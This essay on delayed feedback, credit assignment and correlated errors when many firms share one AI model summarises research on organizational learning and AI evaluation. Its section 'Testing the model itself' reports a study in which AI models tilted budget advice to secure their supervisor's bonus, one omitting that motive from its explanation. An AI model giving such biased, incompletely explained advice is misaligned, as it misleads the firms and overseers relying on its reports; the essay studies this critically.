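Unlike simulated organizations, managers start with experience and expectations. In *Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance*, Rahmandad and Gary (2018) asked people to run a simulated service firm by setting pay and deciding how to organize the work. Participants could keep labour costs low with simple, standardized jobs, or invest in training, better pay and more responsibility for staff. The second strategy was 50 percent more profitable in the long run, but its costs came before its benefits.

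In *If higher pay is profitable, why is it so rare?*, Rahmandad and Ton describe two similar profit peaks in a model they based on case studies of service firms. They note that few firms choose the high-pay strategy.

Rahmandad and Gary recruited 859 people online, and 249 passed a screening test and completed the experiment attentively. Each person practised for four rounds of 24 simulated quarters, then chose a final strategy. The researchers randomly varied whether delays were long or short and whether results were noisy.

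Long delays drew people towards the cheap, quick strategy. When results were free of noise, long delays lowered the performance of people's final strategies by 3,448 points on the study's measure. Noise lowered it by 1,603 points when delays were short, but by only about 230 when they were long. Perhaps noise did little further harm to people whom the delay had already misled. However, the estimate of this difference is imprecise, and all the factors in the analysis together explained only 7 percent of the variation in performance.

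*Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies* (Rahmandad and Gary, 2023) reports two experiments whose participants included experienced managers. Longer delays led both managers and other participants towards strategies with quick returns. Delay and uncertainty also made people more likely to stick with the strategy they had favoured before they started. Managers were more confident in their initial views, and late, uncertain results gave them little reason to abandon those views, so they did worse than the other participants when the simulated firm did not work as they expected.

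### Separate firms, same mistake

Delay made organizations differ more from one another in the 2008 simulations, but it tended to make people more alike in the experiments. This is probably because the simulated organizations fell into arbitrary cycles, while the people were choosing between two recognizable strategies, one of which brought benefits sooner. Rahmandad and Gary expect decision-makers to converge when they start with similar beliefs and the task is complex. Competing managers who learned the same rules of thumb could therefore make the same mistake without speaking to each other or using the same software.

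Delay makes it harder to blame an AI model for a mistake that many firms share. Suppose an investigator finds that most of the several hundred firms in the running example invested too little. Many of them consulted the same model, which could have caused the error. But because investment costs money now and pays off in three years, delay alone could also push firms towards small budgets, including firms that never opened the model's answer. Similar errors do not prove that the firms shared a model, or that the model caused the errors if they did.

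Delay would be expected to cause underinvestment, so underinvestment is weak evidence of a shared model bias. Widespread overspending on slow projects would be harder to explain by delay, though a boom or a tax incentive might still account for it. The model could also have worsened an existing tendency to underinvest, since managers who already want to spend less may readily accept a low recommendation.

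### Why blaming the workers seems to work

Delay can also make a wrong explanation look right. *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002) examines two improvement programmes at a US carmaker's electronic components division, using interviews with 56 people. One programme cut the average time to make a product from about 15 days to less than one. The other, launched by the same executive, was meant to speed up product development but missed most of its goals. Senior managers said the engineers lacked discipline. The engineers said the new process was good but left them too little time for design work.

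In Repenning and Sterman's explanation, a manager sees that staff are producing too little. The cause could be a fault in the process, such as a worn machine, or a lack of effort. Effort is easier to blame because it comes just before the output and in the same place, whereas a fault in the process may have gone unnoticed for months. So the manager demands more. If the staff are already fully occupied, they can produce more only by dropping maintenance, training and experiments.

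When a manager puts pressure on staff, output rises almost at once. The manager does not see what the staff have stopped doing, especially if they hide their shortcuts, and concludes that they had been slacking. Months later, the neglected faults cause more defects and output falls. The manager does not connect the fall with the earlier pressure and decides that the staff have become lazy again. Repenning and Sterman call this a self-confirming attribution error. The Systems Thinker's *Superstitious Learning*, a shorter account of the research for managers, uses the older term "superstitious learning" for the same process.

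One boss in the study required a project manager to call every hour until a late prototype met its specifications. The team was already working around the clock, and the calls took time away from the repair. When the team soon solved the problem anyway, it strengthened the boss's belief in firm intervention.

The damage may not appear even after several cuts to maintenance. Suppose a factory has 100 faults in its equipment and procedures. Each month, ten new faults appear and the staff fix 15. If production pressure reduces repairs to 12 a month, the number of faults still falls, so the cut seems harmless. If a second cut reduces repairs to eight, the number begins to rise by two a month. By then, the managers have what they see as good evidence that they can safely save time on maintenance.

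Escaping is difficult for the same reason. Stopping a machine to repair it reduces output that day, while the benefit may take months to appear. Managers who judge the repair programme too soon will conclude that it has failed. Repenning and Sterman report that improvements to a simple manufacturing process often show within a year, while improvements to product development can take several years. The different outcomes of the two programmes fit this pattern.

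The study is better evidence of how the error could arise than of how common it is. It covers one division, and the researchers chose its two programmes because one had clearly succeeded and the other had failed. They also relied on people's memories after both programmes had ended, especially for the product development programme, whose long projects had produced few figures that could settle the argument.

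### Three years after the budget

Suppose one of the firms in the running example plans to invest $10 million, but the AI model recommends $9.6 million. The board follows the advice, and the firm has $400,000 more cash at the end of the first year. This early result makes both the budget and the model look good.

In the third year, orders exceed the factory's capacity, and the board sets higher targets for the factory's manager. Staff postpone maintenance and work overtime, so output rises within weeks, and the board concludes that the factory was badly run. A year later, the machines break down more often and capacity is even tighter. The board can now blame the manager for two bad years, and it has little reason to reconsider the budget, which it remembers as a saving.

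If the board dismisses the manager, it also loses someone who knows how to turn the firm's earlier investments into finished products. The finance director who remembers how closely the board followed the model may have left too. By then, the firm has probably moved to a newer version of the model. Even if the board traced the shortage to the original recommendation, it would still have to find out whether the new version tends to make similar recommendations.

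## Dividing credit when many decisions produce one result

Even a firm that saw its results immediately would struggle to learn from them if many people's decisions contributed to each result. This is called the structural credit assignment problem. The effect of any one decision is hard to see because everyone else's luck also affects the result, and some decisions help or harm only in combination with others.

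### How other people's luck hides a decision

Suppose *N* people each make one decision, and their contributions add up to a single result. Each contribution varies by chance, independently of the others, with standard deviation *s*. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the result has a variance of *Ns*² and a standard deviation of *s*√*N*. If one person makes a change that improves the average result by *d*, the size of the improvement relative to the noise is:

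*d* / (*s*√*N*).

If *d* is half of *s*, this ratio is 0.5 with one decider and 0.05 with 100.

To detect the improvement, the firm could compare a group of results with the change to a group without it. The standard formula for the number of results it needs in each group is:

*n* = 15.7 × *Ns*²/*d*².

This gives the firm an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of size *d* and a 5 percent chance of seeing an effect if there is none. With *d* = 0.5*s*, the firm needs about 63 results per group with one decider and about 6,300 with 100 deciders. At one result a week, the comparison would take about two and a half years with one decider and about 240 years with 100.

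If a change has twice the effect, doubling *d*, the firm needs only a quarter as many results to detect it, or about 1,600 per group with 100 deciders. Shared luck raises the number needed. If the contributions of any two deciders have a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because they all depend on the economy, the firm needs about 68,000 results per group at the original *d*.

Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, measured this kind of noise in a game where AI agents choose among crowded resources and all receive the same score. The variance of each agent's learning signal rose from 8.9 with five agents to about 5,700 with 1,500. The variance grew about 640-fold while the number of agents grew 300-fold, which is slightly faster than the simple formula predicts.

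A bias that affects all the decisions is much easier to detect in the total than a bias in one of them. If one AI model lowers each of 100 contributions by *d*, the result falls by 100*d*, while the noise is still only 10*s*. With *d* = 0.5*s*, the fall is five times the noise, so the firm could detect it from a handful of results if it had comparable results produced without the model. The firm would then know that the decisions had together done harm, but not how much each had contributed.

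### The result with a decision and without it

The simplest rule is to divide the credit equally among the decisions. Minsky thought this would work only when they contribute more or less independently. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) similarly objects that equal credit in a team of AI agents gives a pivotal message the same weight as a routine one.

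Researchers who train such teams often use the difference reward instead. *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems* (2019) defines it as:

*D* = *G* − *G*′,

where *G* is the actual result and *G*′ is the result the group would have had without one member's contribution. Everyone else's luck is in both terms, so when contributions simply add up, it cancels out completely and the √*N* problem disappears.

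Chung, Chow and Tumer (2018), in *When Less is More*, used difference rewards in a puzzle where each of 100 agents chooses one of ten nights to visit a bar. A night with *a* visitors is worth 10 × exp(−(*a* − 10)²/10), which peaks at 10 for ten visitors and falls to about 2 for 14. Without any one of those 14, the night would be worth about 4, so each of them gets a difference reward of about −2. An agent that received only the total for all ten nights would not know whether its own night had been too crowded.

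Difference rewards need not add up to the total harm. The 14 visitors' penalties total about 29, although overcrowding reduced the value of the night by only 8.

The same thing can happen with just two decisions. Suppose a firm sets a low investment budget, and its sales department promises customers faster delivery. The factory could handle either decision alone, but together they cause delays that cost $100,000. Removing either decision would have prevented the loss, so the difference reward assigns the full $100,000 to each, for a total of $200,000, twice the actual loss.

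If either decision alone would have caused the whole loss, removing just one of them would change nothing. The difference reward for each decision would then be zero, and neither would count as a cause under the but-for test.

### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, always divides up exactly the whole loss. To calculate it, imagine adding the decisions one at a time and charging each for the extra harm that appears when it joins. A decision's Shapley value is its average charge over every possible order:

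Shapley value of *i* = average of [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where *S* is the set of decisions that came before *i*, and *v* is the harm that a set of decisions does by itself.

If the budget is added first, no harm appears until the promise is added, so the promise is assigned all 100. In the opposite order, the budget is assigned all 100. Averaging the two orders gives each decision a Shapley value of 50.

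| How the harm arises | Difference reward: budget / promise | Total | Shapley value: budget / promise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only from both together | 100 / 100 | 200 | 50 / 50 | 100 |
| From either one alone | 0 / 0 | 0 | 50 / 50 | 100 |
| Separately, 60 and 40 | 60 / 40 | 100 | 60 / 40 | 100 |

The Shapley value and the difference reward agree when the decisions do not interact. When they do interact, *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) proves that no single number for each decider can account for the value of every possible group. For instance, when only the combination does harm, the low budget has a Shapley value of 50, even though it does no harm alone and correcting it would save the full 100. The Shapley value is useful for dividing up a loss, but a manager who wants to know what correcting one decision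 would have saved needs the difference reward.

The answer also depends on what the investigator counts as a participant. Suppose three decisions cause a loss of 100 only in combination, and the same AI model shaped two of them. Each decision has a Shapley value of about 33, so the model's two decisions account for about 67. If the investigator treats the model as one participant and the remaining decision as another, the model's share is 50. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, so the investigator has to choose the unit before calculating.

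### What an institution would need to know

Chung and colleagues could calculate what the result would have been without a given agent because they had written the formula for the score. As Yang and Liu point out, difference rewards require either that formula or a simulator, and a firm usually has neither. If it uses last year's result instead, everyone's luck will have changed and will no longer cancel out. The difference between two years has a standard deviation of *s*√(2*N*), which is larger than that of a single year's result.

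Shapley values require even more information, because an exact calculation needs the result of every combination of decisions. Ten decisions have 1,024 combinations and 20 have more than a million, but the firm sees the result of only the combination that happened. The method is more practical for developers of AI agents, who can rerun the same task with different combinations. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), for example, describes a training method that combines Shapley-based credit with a reward for the team's final answer and another for using tools correctly.

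The institution must also decide what "without" means. Ben-Gal and Tong distinguish between removing an agent's output and replacing it with what that agent would produce on average. A firm cannot remove its budget, so the investigator has to compare it with another budget. In the earlier example, the AI model recommended $9.6 million, which was less than the board had planned to invest. But if the investigator compares that amount with a budget of $9 million from the year before, the model seems to have raised investment.

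Results alone are not enough to divide credit among decisions, however many results there are. Suppose two firms each have two managers, and each manager chooses correctly half the time. In one firm the result depends only on the first manager's choice, and in the other it depends only on the second's. Both firms succeed half the time, so nobody could tell them apart without a record of who chose what. Ben-Gal and Tong prove a general version of this point.

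A firm can also misjudge its advisers if it credits only the one it followed. In Ben-Gal and Tong's example, a program called a router uses agent 1's answer 80 percent of the time and agent 2's the rest. When both answers are correct, agent 1 adds nothing, because agent 2's answer would have done as well. If only the chosen agent receives the reward, agent 1 still gets an average credit of 0.8. A firm that nearly always takes an AI model's advice could overrate the model in the same way.

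Ben-Gal and Tong also tried to estimate contributions from ordinary training records, in which the router had used only one agent's answer each time. After training, when the router chose some agents much more often than others, the learning signal from one such estimate was about 15 times as noisy as the signal from giving every agent the shared reward, because the few results from rarely chosen agents had to be weighted so heavily. When a router chose among nine agents at random, the agents that learned from estimated contributions beat those that learned from the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. In a separate experiment with three agents, learning from estimated contributions had no clear advantage.

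Firms can sometimes get useful comparisons by moving people between teams. *Teams Heterogeneity Sorting and Complementarity* describes ways to estimate individual contributions when only team output is visible by following people who work in different teams over time. If Ann and Bob produce 10 units together, Ann and Cara 14, and Bob and Cara 12, then Ann contributes 6, Bob 4 and Cara 8, assuming their contributions simply add together. But if every team uses the same AI model, firms cannot use these comparisons to separate the model's contribution from everything else the teams have in common.

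### When everyone corrects the same error

People whose decisions contribute to one result are often all learning from it. The discussion so far has assumed that the others keep doing the same thing while one person's decision is examined. *Adaptive Coordination of a Learning Team* (Lounamaa and March, 1987) models two team members who revise their beliefs about each other and a coordinator who adjusts how the team coordinates. In the model, learning could greatly improve the team's performance, but it often went wrong when all three learned at once, when members were biased about who had caused a result, or when they misread the result.

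Simultaneous learning can fail even without luck or bias. For example, a shop is 100 units short, so the purchasing department and the warehouse each order 100 more. The shop now has 100 too many, so each department cuts its next order by 100, and the shortage returns.

If *N* departments each correct a fraction *k* of the error *m*, then:

new *m* = (1 − *Nk*)*m*.

If two departments each correct the whole error, they produce an equal error in the opposite direction every round, and if three do, the error doubles in size each round. If each of *N* departments corrects 1/*N* of the error, it disappears in one round. But a department cannot work out its share without knowing how many others are responding.

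Panait and Luke (2003), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, call the wider problem co-adaptation. When one learner improves its behaviour, the others respond, and the improvement may no longer suit the situation. The learners' behaviour can become cyclic or chaotic.

Lounamaa and March suggest learning more slowly, making fewer changes at once, and adjusting their size. In the shop, either department could fix the shortage if the other did nothing.

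### Mutual confusion and joint myopia

Learners face a harder problem when they do not know what a good result looks like. In *Coordinated Exploration*, Knudsen and Srikanth (2014) simulated two specialists designing a windmill. A structural engineer chooses one of 64 materials and an aerodynamics engineer chooses one of 64 shapes, which gives 4,096 possible designs. One design is worth 1, another is worth 0.5, and the rest are worth nothing.

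The engineers begin with only a rough picture of the options. Each chooses the category that looks best on average, such as "wood" or "curved", and they test a random design from that combination. If its value differs from what they expected, each engineer divides their own category more finely, for example by splitting wood into hardwood and softwood. Knudsen and Srikanth ran each arrangement 300 times for 500 rounds:

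| Arrangement | Average final value |
|---|---|
| Two specialists, no communication | 0.70 |
| Two specialists, communicating about once in 20 rounds | 0.97 |
| Two specialists, communicating about once in 10 rounds | 0.93 |
| Two specialists, communicating about once in 2 rounds | 0.91 |
| Two specialists with the same initial picture, no later communication | 0.85 |
| One person who learns about both fields | 0.90 |
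| Two people who each learn about both fields, no communication | 0.60 |

In a simulation, specialists who did not communicate suffered from mutual confusion. Sometimes one aimed for the best design and the other for the second best, and the combination was worthless. Neither could tell whose choice was wrong, so one might change a correct belief while the other kept a mistaken one. At the end of the simulation, the average specialist was still revising their categories in almost 90 percent of rounds.

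More knowledge did not solve this. One person who learned about both fields reached 0.90, but two such people who did not communicate reached only 0.60, which was lower than what two specialists reached.

Communication reduced the confusion, but too much caused joint myopia, in which partners concentrate on options that both already find attractive and neglect the rest. Pairs that communicated every other round had almost stopped refining their categories within 50 rounds, while pairs that communicated rarely were still refining them after 250. If every pair found one of the two valuable designs, the averages imply that about 94 percent of pairs that communicated once in 20 rounds found the better one, compared with 82 percent of those that communicated every other round.

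Random experimentation made performance worse, especially for specialists who did not communicate. Some experimentation helps in most models of a single learner, but here each engineer's experiments also made the results harder for the other to interpret.

The figure of once in 20 rounds is not a guide for real teams, because Knudsen and Srikanth assumed that results contained no noise and that engineers understood each other perfectly. They also found that more communication helps when the main difficulty is making choices that fit together rather than finding good options. They did not include AI advice, but an AI that advised both engineers might work like the shared initial picture, reducing their confusion while leading both to overlook the same designs.

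### Changing one thing at a time

One way to avoid mutual confusion is for only one person to change anything until the result is clear. *Learning from Failure* (Blume and Franco, 2002) studies groups whose members cannot reliably see one another's actions and know only that some combinations succeed and the rest fail. Suppose two managers each have two options, and one of the four combinations works. If only one manager starts with the right option and both switch after every failure, they will never succeed. If both choose at random each time, they need four attempts on average. If they take turns switching, they try all four combinations within four attempts and need 2.5 on average.

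Taking turns takes time and requires the managers to agree on who goes first. Yang and Liu note that in a training method that updates agents one by one, each agent must wait for all those before it. If a firm needs 126 weekly results to test one change, testing ten changes in turn will take about 24 years, and any faults that the later changes would fix will keep doing harm in the meantime.

Letting some people learn while others wait can be a useful compromise. In Chung and colleagues' bar puzzle, each agent decided at random whether to learn, and was more likely to learn if its difference reward was small. The group started more slowly but reached good performance sooner than when all 100 agents learned from the start, and its final performance was similar. This worked even when only about half of the agents were learning at any time. But each agent received an exact difference reward,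 which a firm could not give its staff.

Testing changes separately can also miss harm that they cause only in combination. Suppose the firm tests a low budget, restores the old one, and then tests a promise of faster delivery. It will find each change harmless, although together they would cost it $100,000.

A factorial experiment avoids this by varying several things at once in a planned way. The firm could randomly decide which branches get the low budget and, separately, which promise faster delivery. Some branches would do both, so the firm could see the combined harm. If the effects simply add up, the firm can use the same results to test several changes and spend much less time waiting. But it needs many comparable branches, and measuring how changes interact requires more results than measuring their separate effects.

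### Players who changed the wrong thing

An experiment with two AI advisers suggests that people may correct a less important decision after a failure. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) analysed data from 26 people who each played six naval battle games of up to seven minutes. Once a minute, players decided how many of their five aircraft to use for attack and defence. One AI adviser recommended a number for defence and the other a number for attack. Players could see a running score, but the final score appeared only at the end of each game.

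The timing of defence mattered more than the timing of attack. Players tended to score higher when they sent defenders late and gradually, but the defence adviser generally recommended sending them immediately and together. But after games with a final score of zero, players who kept the same defensive strategy often switched from attacking early to attacking late. After better games, they were more likely to keep their timing. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players had trouble identifying which decision caused the loss and blamed the wrong part of their strategy.

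The researchers tested whether the relationship between attack timing and changes in strategy depended on the previous result. The chi-squared statistic was 9.18 (*p* = 0.002), so a pattern this strong would be unlikely if there were no such link. When they included players who had made moderate changes to their defence, the statistic was 8.01 (*p* = 0.005). Players also shifted towards more defensive strategies after heavy losses than after large wins (*p* = 0.043), but this difference was not statistically significant when milder results were included (*p* = 0.135).

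The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. The published coefficients and standard errors imply that the main test used only 27 pairs of consecutive games. In 15 pairs, the player had attacked early in the first game, and 11 of those attacks scored zero. In the other 12, the player had attacked late, and only two scored zero. These totals reproduce the statistic of 9.18, and they seem to include both players who kept their timing and players who changed it. If so, the test shows that early attackers lost more often, but not that losing made them switch. The higher loss rate would also cast doubt on the idea that attack timing mattered little, although differences in difficulty between games could explain it.

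Parakh and Feigh also inferred whom players blamed from the players' next decisions. They had asked players about each adviser's mistakes but did not analyse the answers for this study. A player who delayed the attack may have thought the attack adviser was wrong or, as Parakh and Feigh acknowledge, may have thought the defence was too weak and kept aircraft back to strengthen it.

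## How a bias shared through one model hides in separate records

Each of the several hundred firms in the running example has records only of its own projects. The model's bias towards low budgets affects every firm's records, but within any one firm's records it is much smaller than the ordinary variation between projects.

### Why shared errors do not cancel

Suppose *N* firms each make one decision, and each decision misses the best choice by an error with variance *s*². If the errors are independent, the variance of their total is *Ns*², because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If any two errors have a correlation of *r*, each pair of firms adds another 2*rs*². There are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so:

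variance of the total = *Ns*² + *N*(*N* − 1)*rs*² = *Ns*²(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*).

With 1,000 firms and a correlation of 0.05, the variance is about 51 times as large as it would be if the errors were independent, and the standard deviation is about seven times as large.

When the errors of 1,000 firms have a correlation of 0.05, the part they share is negligible at any one firm but dominates the total. Each firm's error consists of a part that all the firms share, with variance *rs*², and a part of its own, with variance (1 − *r*)*s*². The shared part accounts for 5 percent of the variance at each firm. In the total, the firms' own errors largely cancel and contribute 950*s*², while the shared part is added 1,000 times and contributes 50,000*s*², or 98 percent of the total's variance.

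Adding more firms cannot reduce the variance of the average error below *rs*², so 1,000 firms whose errors have a correlation of 0.05 average them out only about as well as 20 independent firms would.

The shared part of the error is also hard to see by comparing the firms. If they all follow the same model in the same year, the model adds the same amount to every error, which moves the average but leaves the differences between firms unchanged.

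### Five extra failures in 500 projects

Suppose projects fail 11 percent of the time when their budgets are set on the model's advice and 10 percent of the time otherwise. A firm that has run 1,000 projects, half of them with the model's advice, can expect 55 failures among the advised projects and 50 among the rest, but the difference has a standard deviation of about ten projects. In nearly three out of ten such firms, the advised projects would fail less often than the others. A standard statistical test would detect the harm only about 8 percent of the time.

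To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the number of projects needed in each group is:

*n* = 7.85 × (0.11 × 0.89 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.01² ≈ 15,000.

To find the harm, one firm would need 30 times as many projects as it has, but 30 such firms could reach that number by pooling their records. The harm is worth finding because five extra failures at each of 300 firms add up to about 1,500, even if five may not matter much to one firm.

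Pooling helps only if the advised and unadvised projects are otherwise similar. If managers consult the model mainly about difficult projects, a larger sample will only give a more precise estimate of the difference in difficulty. Comparing the two groups within each firm, then averaging the differences, at least removes the effect of anything that affects all of a firm's projects equally, such as poor management. The firms would also need to have recorded which projects the model advised on, and be willing to show their failures to competitors.

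The model can influence unadvised projects too. Levitt and March compare how routines spread between organizations to how a disease spreads. Some routines reach everyone from a single source, such as a trade association, while others pass from one organization to the next by contact. A model's advice could spread both ways if managers who never use the model copy the budgets of those who do. If this raised the failure rate of unadvised projects to 10.5 percent, the difference between the groups would halve, and detecting it would require about 60,000 projects in each group, which would take 120 firms.

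### When every firm uses the model

If every firm used the model for every project, the tilt might seem impossible to find. The argument is that people find a cause by comparing cases where it was present with cases where it was absent. Universal use leaves no cases without the model, so by this reasoning a failure rate of 11 percent will look normal and nobody will search for its cause.

Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, made a similar argument about disease. If everyone in a population is exposed to a necessary cause, comparing sick people with healthy ones will reveal only what makes some people more susceptible, not the cause itself. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, for example, researchers would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease.

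Firms that compared their failed projects with their successful ones could make the same mistake. They might correctly find that the failed projects had thinner profit margins or less experienced managers, since such projects are the least able to cope with a small budget. Better managers might well prevent some failures. But these differences would not explain why the failure rate had risen from 10 to 11 percent everywhere.

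Detecting a shared bias requires a comparison, but not necessarily one between firms. Even if every firm uses the same model, a researcher can give it two versions of the same case and compare its answers.

The premise about universal use is rarely quite true. Some managers ignore the model's advice, and others follow it only in part. But the comparison becomes much harder as the number of unadvised projects shrinks. If each firm has 1,000 projects and the failure rates are still 10 and 11 percent, this is how many firms would have to pool their records:

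| Share of projects decided without the model | Firms needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 30 |
| 10% | About 80 |
| 1% | About 710 |
| None | No number is enough |

The last few projects done without AI advice may also be unusual, because a firm that refuses to use AI when all its competitors do probably differs from them in other ways.

The firms could also compare their records from before and after they adopted the model. Thirty firms, each with 500 projects from before and 500 from after, could together detect a rise of one percentage point. They could not easily tell whether the model had caused it, because a mild recession or a change in the kinds of projects they took on could have the same effect. It would be easier to tell if the firms had adopted the model at different times.

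The old records are useful only if someone consults them. If an organization bases its targets on its recent performance, 11 percent will become the new standard within a few years. Comparing it with the industry average will not reveal the problem either, because the average has also risen.

### Testing the model itself

*Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) tested whether AI models would recommend cutting an investment to help their supervisor earn a bonus. Eight models from different developers were given a decision at a fictional company, such as whether to keep spending $75,000 on a research programme. They also saw a document showing that the chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if the company's operating income reached $9.8 million. The forecast was $40,000 above this target in half of the trials and $30,000 below it in the other half, where ending the programme would secure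 the bonus.

So and Imas told every model to be objective. They varied whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an external auditor, and measured how much of the spending it recommended cutting.

When the bonus was at stake, models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting an additional 8.1 percent of the $75,000 budget, or about $6,000. The increase was 3.5 percentage points for models that reported to the board and 4.3 points for those that reported to the auditor, so the bonus seemed to influence the advice even when models did not report to the chief executive. The bonus had no detectable effect on a decision about buying equipment, which would not have changed operating income.

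The evidence for loyalty to the supervisor is weaker than the evidence that the bonus mattered. The gap between the chief executive and the auditor was 3.8 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.065 on a one-sided test). The gap was 4.2 points when So and Imas combined the board and auditor trials (*p* = 0.027). In another test with four of the models, the bonus raised the recommended cut by 12.2 points when it went to the model's supervisor and by 4.2 points when it went to another executive.

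In a second experiment, So and Imas told the models how much future value the cut would sacrifice. The gap between the chief executive and the auditor was 7.8 points, but mostly because models that reported to the auditor became more reluctant to cut when the bonus was at stake. That figure excludes one model, which So and Imas dropped after seeing that its results went strongly in the opposite direction. With that model included, the gap was 4.2 points.

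A firm would have trouble finding this kind of bias in its own records. In one trial, the model calculated in its written reasoning that ending the research programme would secure the bonus. Its explanation to the chief executive left this out and gave ordinary business reasons, including the departure of the lead chemist. So and Imas do not treat the omission as proof of deliberate concealment. But a director who read only the explanation would have seen a reasonable case for ending the programme.

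The tilt also varied between models. In the main experiment, five of the eight recommended significantly larger cuts, by 9.5 to 18.8 points, when they reported to the chief executive and the bonus was at stake. The other three showed no significant increase. The experiment cannot show how common the problem is, because So and Imas chose the eight partly because pilot tests suggested that some would respond more than others, and none was among the strongest models available by late 2026. The problem may be fairly easy to reduce, though. When So and Imas told four models that the bonus was a conflict of interest and must not influence their advice, the bonus's effect fell from 9.7 points to 1.9.

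Direct tests have two limits. Comparing a model's answers to different versions of a case can reveal that it responds to something it should ignore, but not that it recommends budgets 4 percent too low in every version. To find that error, the tester would have to know the right budget. A test also cannot show how many managers followed the advice or what happened to their firms.

An average across many firms could hide the effect the test found. If only one firm in ten had a chief executive close to a bonus target, an eight-point effect at those firms would change the average by less than one point.

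### When agreement is only an echo

Levitt and March's warning about pooled experience also applies to managers who compare notes, because they may only be repeating advice that the same model gave each of them.

Suppose a manager thinks a budget cut is equally likely to be right or wrong, and asks five managers at other firms, each of whom is right 60 percent of the time. If they judge independently and all recommend the cut, the odds that it is right are 1.5⁵ to 1, a probability of 88 percent. But if all five repeat the advice of a single model that is right 60 percent of the time, the probability is only 60 percent, and a manager who has already asked that model learns nothing more from the five conversations.

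Auditors can provide false reassurance in the same way. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, discusses software that one AI model writes and another checks. Verification standards try to make the checker independent by requiring separate teams, managers and budgets. Ghanem argues that this does not make the errors independent if both organizations use the same model. Let *b* be the probability that the first model makes a mistake in a given case, and *t* the probability that the checker misses it. Then:

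probability of an undetected mistake = average *b* × average *t* + covariance of *b* and *t*.

The covariance is positive when the model and the checker tend to fail on the same cases. Suppose one case in ten is unusual. The model makes a mistake in 2 percent of ordinary cases and 40 percent of unusual ones, while the checker misses 10 percent of the mistakes in ordinary cases and 80 percent in unusual ones. Multiplying the model's average mistake rate by the checker's average miss rate gives an estimate that 1 percent of all cases contain an undetected mistake. The true figure is 3.4 percent, because most mistakes occur in the unusual cases, where the checker misses the most.

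Ghanem suggests measuring the problem by planting mistakes from another source and comparing the checker's miss rate on those with its miss rate on the model's own mistakes. The article reports no new experiment, so its claim that AI models will fail together when they write, defend and attack the same software remains a hypothesis.

### Different models, similar mistakes

Choosing a different model from everyone else may do less to avoid shared errors than a firm hopes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

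Models from the same company shared more errors. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for which companies made them. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. A firm that buys from two companies may therefore have less variety in its models than it thinks.

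Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that used AI models to rank the same applicants for the same job. Each firm interviewed its top quarter. If the rankings had been random, only about 0.3 percent of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent received none. Some of them may have been unsuitable, so the models' shared errors may not explain the whole difference.

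Computer programs allow a clearer test, because a program either produces the correct output or does not. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to solve 224 programming problems. On average, about 66 percent of program pairs failed the same tests significantly more often than if their failures had been independent.

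Nogueira and colleagues then combined programs by majority vote. Single programs solved a problem completely 88 percent of the time, and groups of five did so 91 percent. That gain was 44 percent of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the vote achieved only 24 percent of the possible improvement. Changing the style of the prompt made almost no difference, so firms that use the same model probably get little protection from writing their own prompts.

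Retraining a model would fix only some shared errors. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) separate errors that come from randomness in the training process from errors that come from the training data. Training several models on the same data can help with the first kind, because the models may not all make the same mistakes, but it cannot supply missing data. For example, if one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a particular group of well-qualified people, a random sample of 1,000 records has a 37 percent chance of containing none of them, and every model trained on that sample might reject them all. A sample would need about 4,600 records to bring the chance of missing the group below 1 percent.

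People also make the same mistakes without sharing a model. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers each independently write a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents and ran the 48 programs that passed an initial check on a million test cases. At least two programs failed in 429 of those cases, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

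Many of these failures had the same cause. The task required the smallest circle containing three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. The mistake appeared in programs by different agents and in different programming languages.

Ron and colleagues found that voting still helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But more than half of the 387 came from one very poor program that failed 10,469 times, which two better programs could easily outvote. The 95th percentile hardly changed, falling from 429 to 419. Voting mostly removed the mistakes that one program made alone and left those that programs shared.

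Researchers may be able to predict which models will fail together. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how well a compression program could shrink two models' answers together, which indicates how much structure the answers share. They corrected for length and for the characters used, then compared the results with the models' errors on ten unrelated benchmarks.

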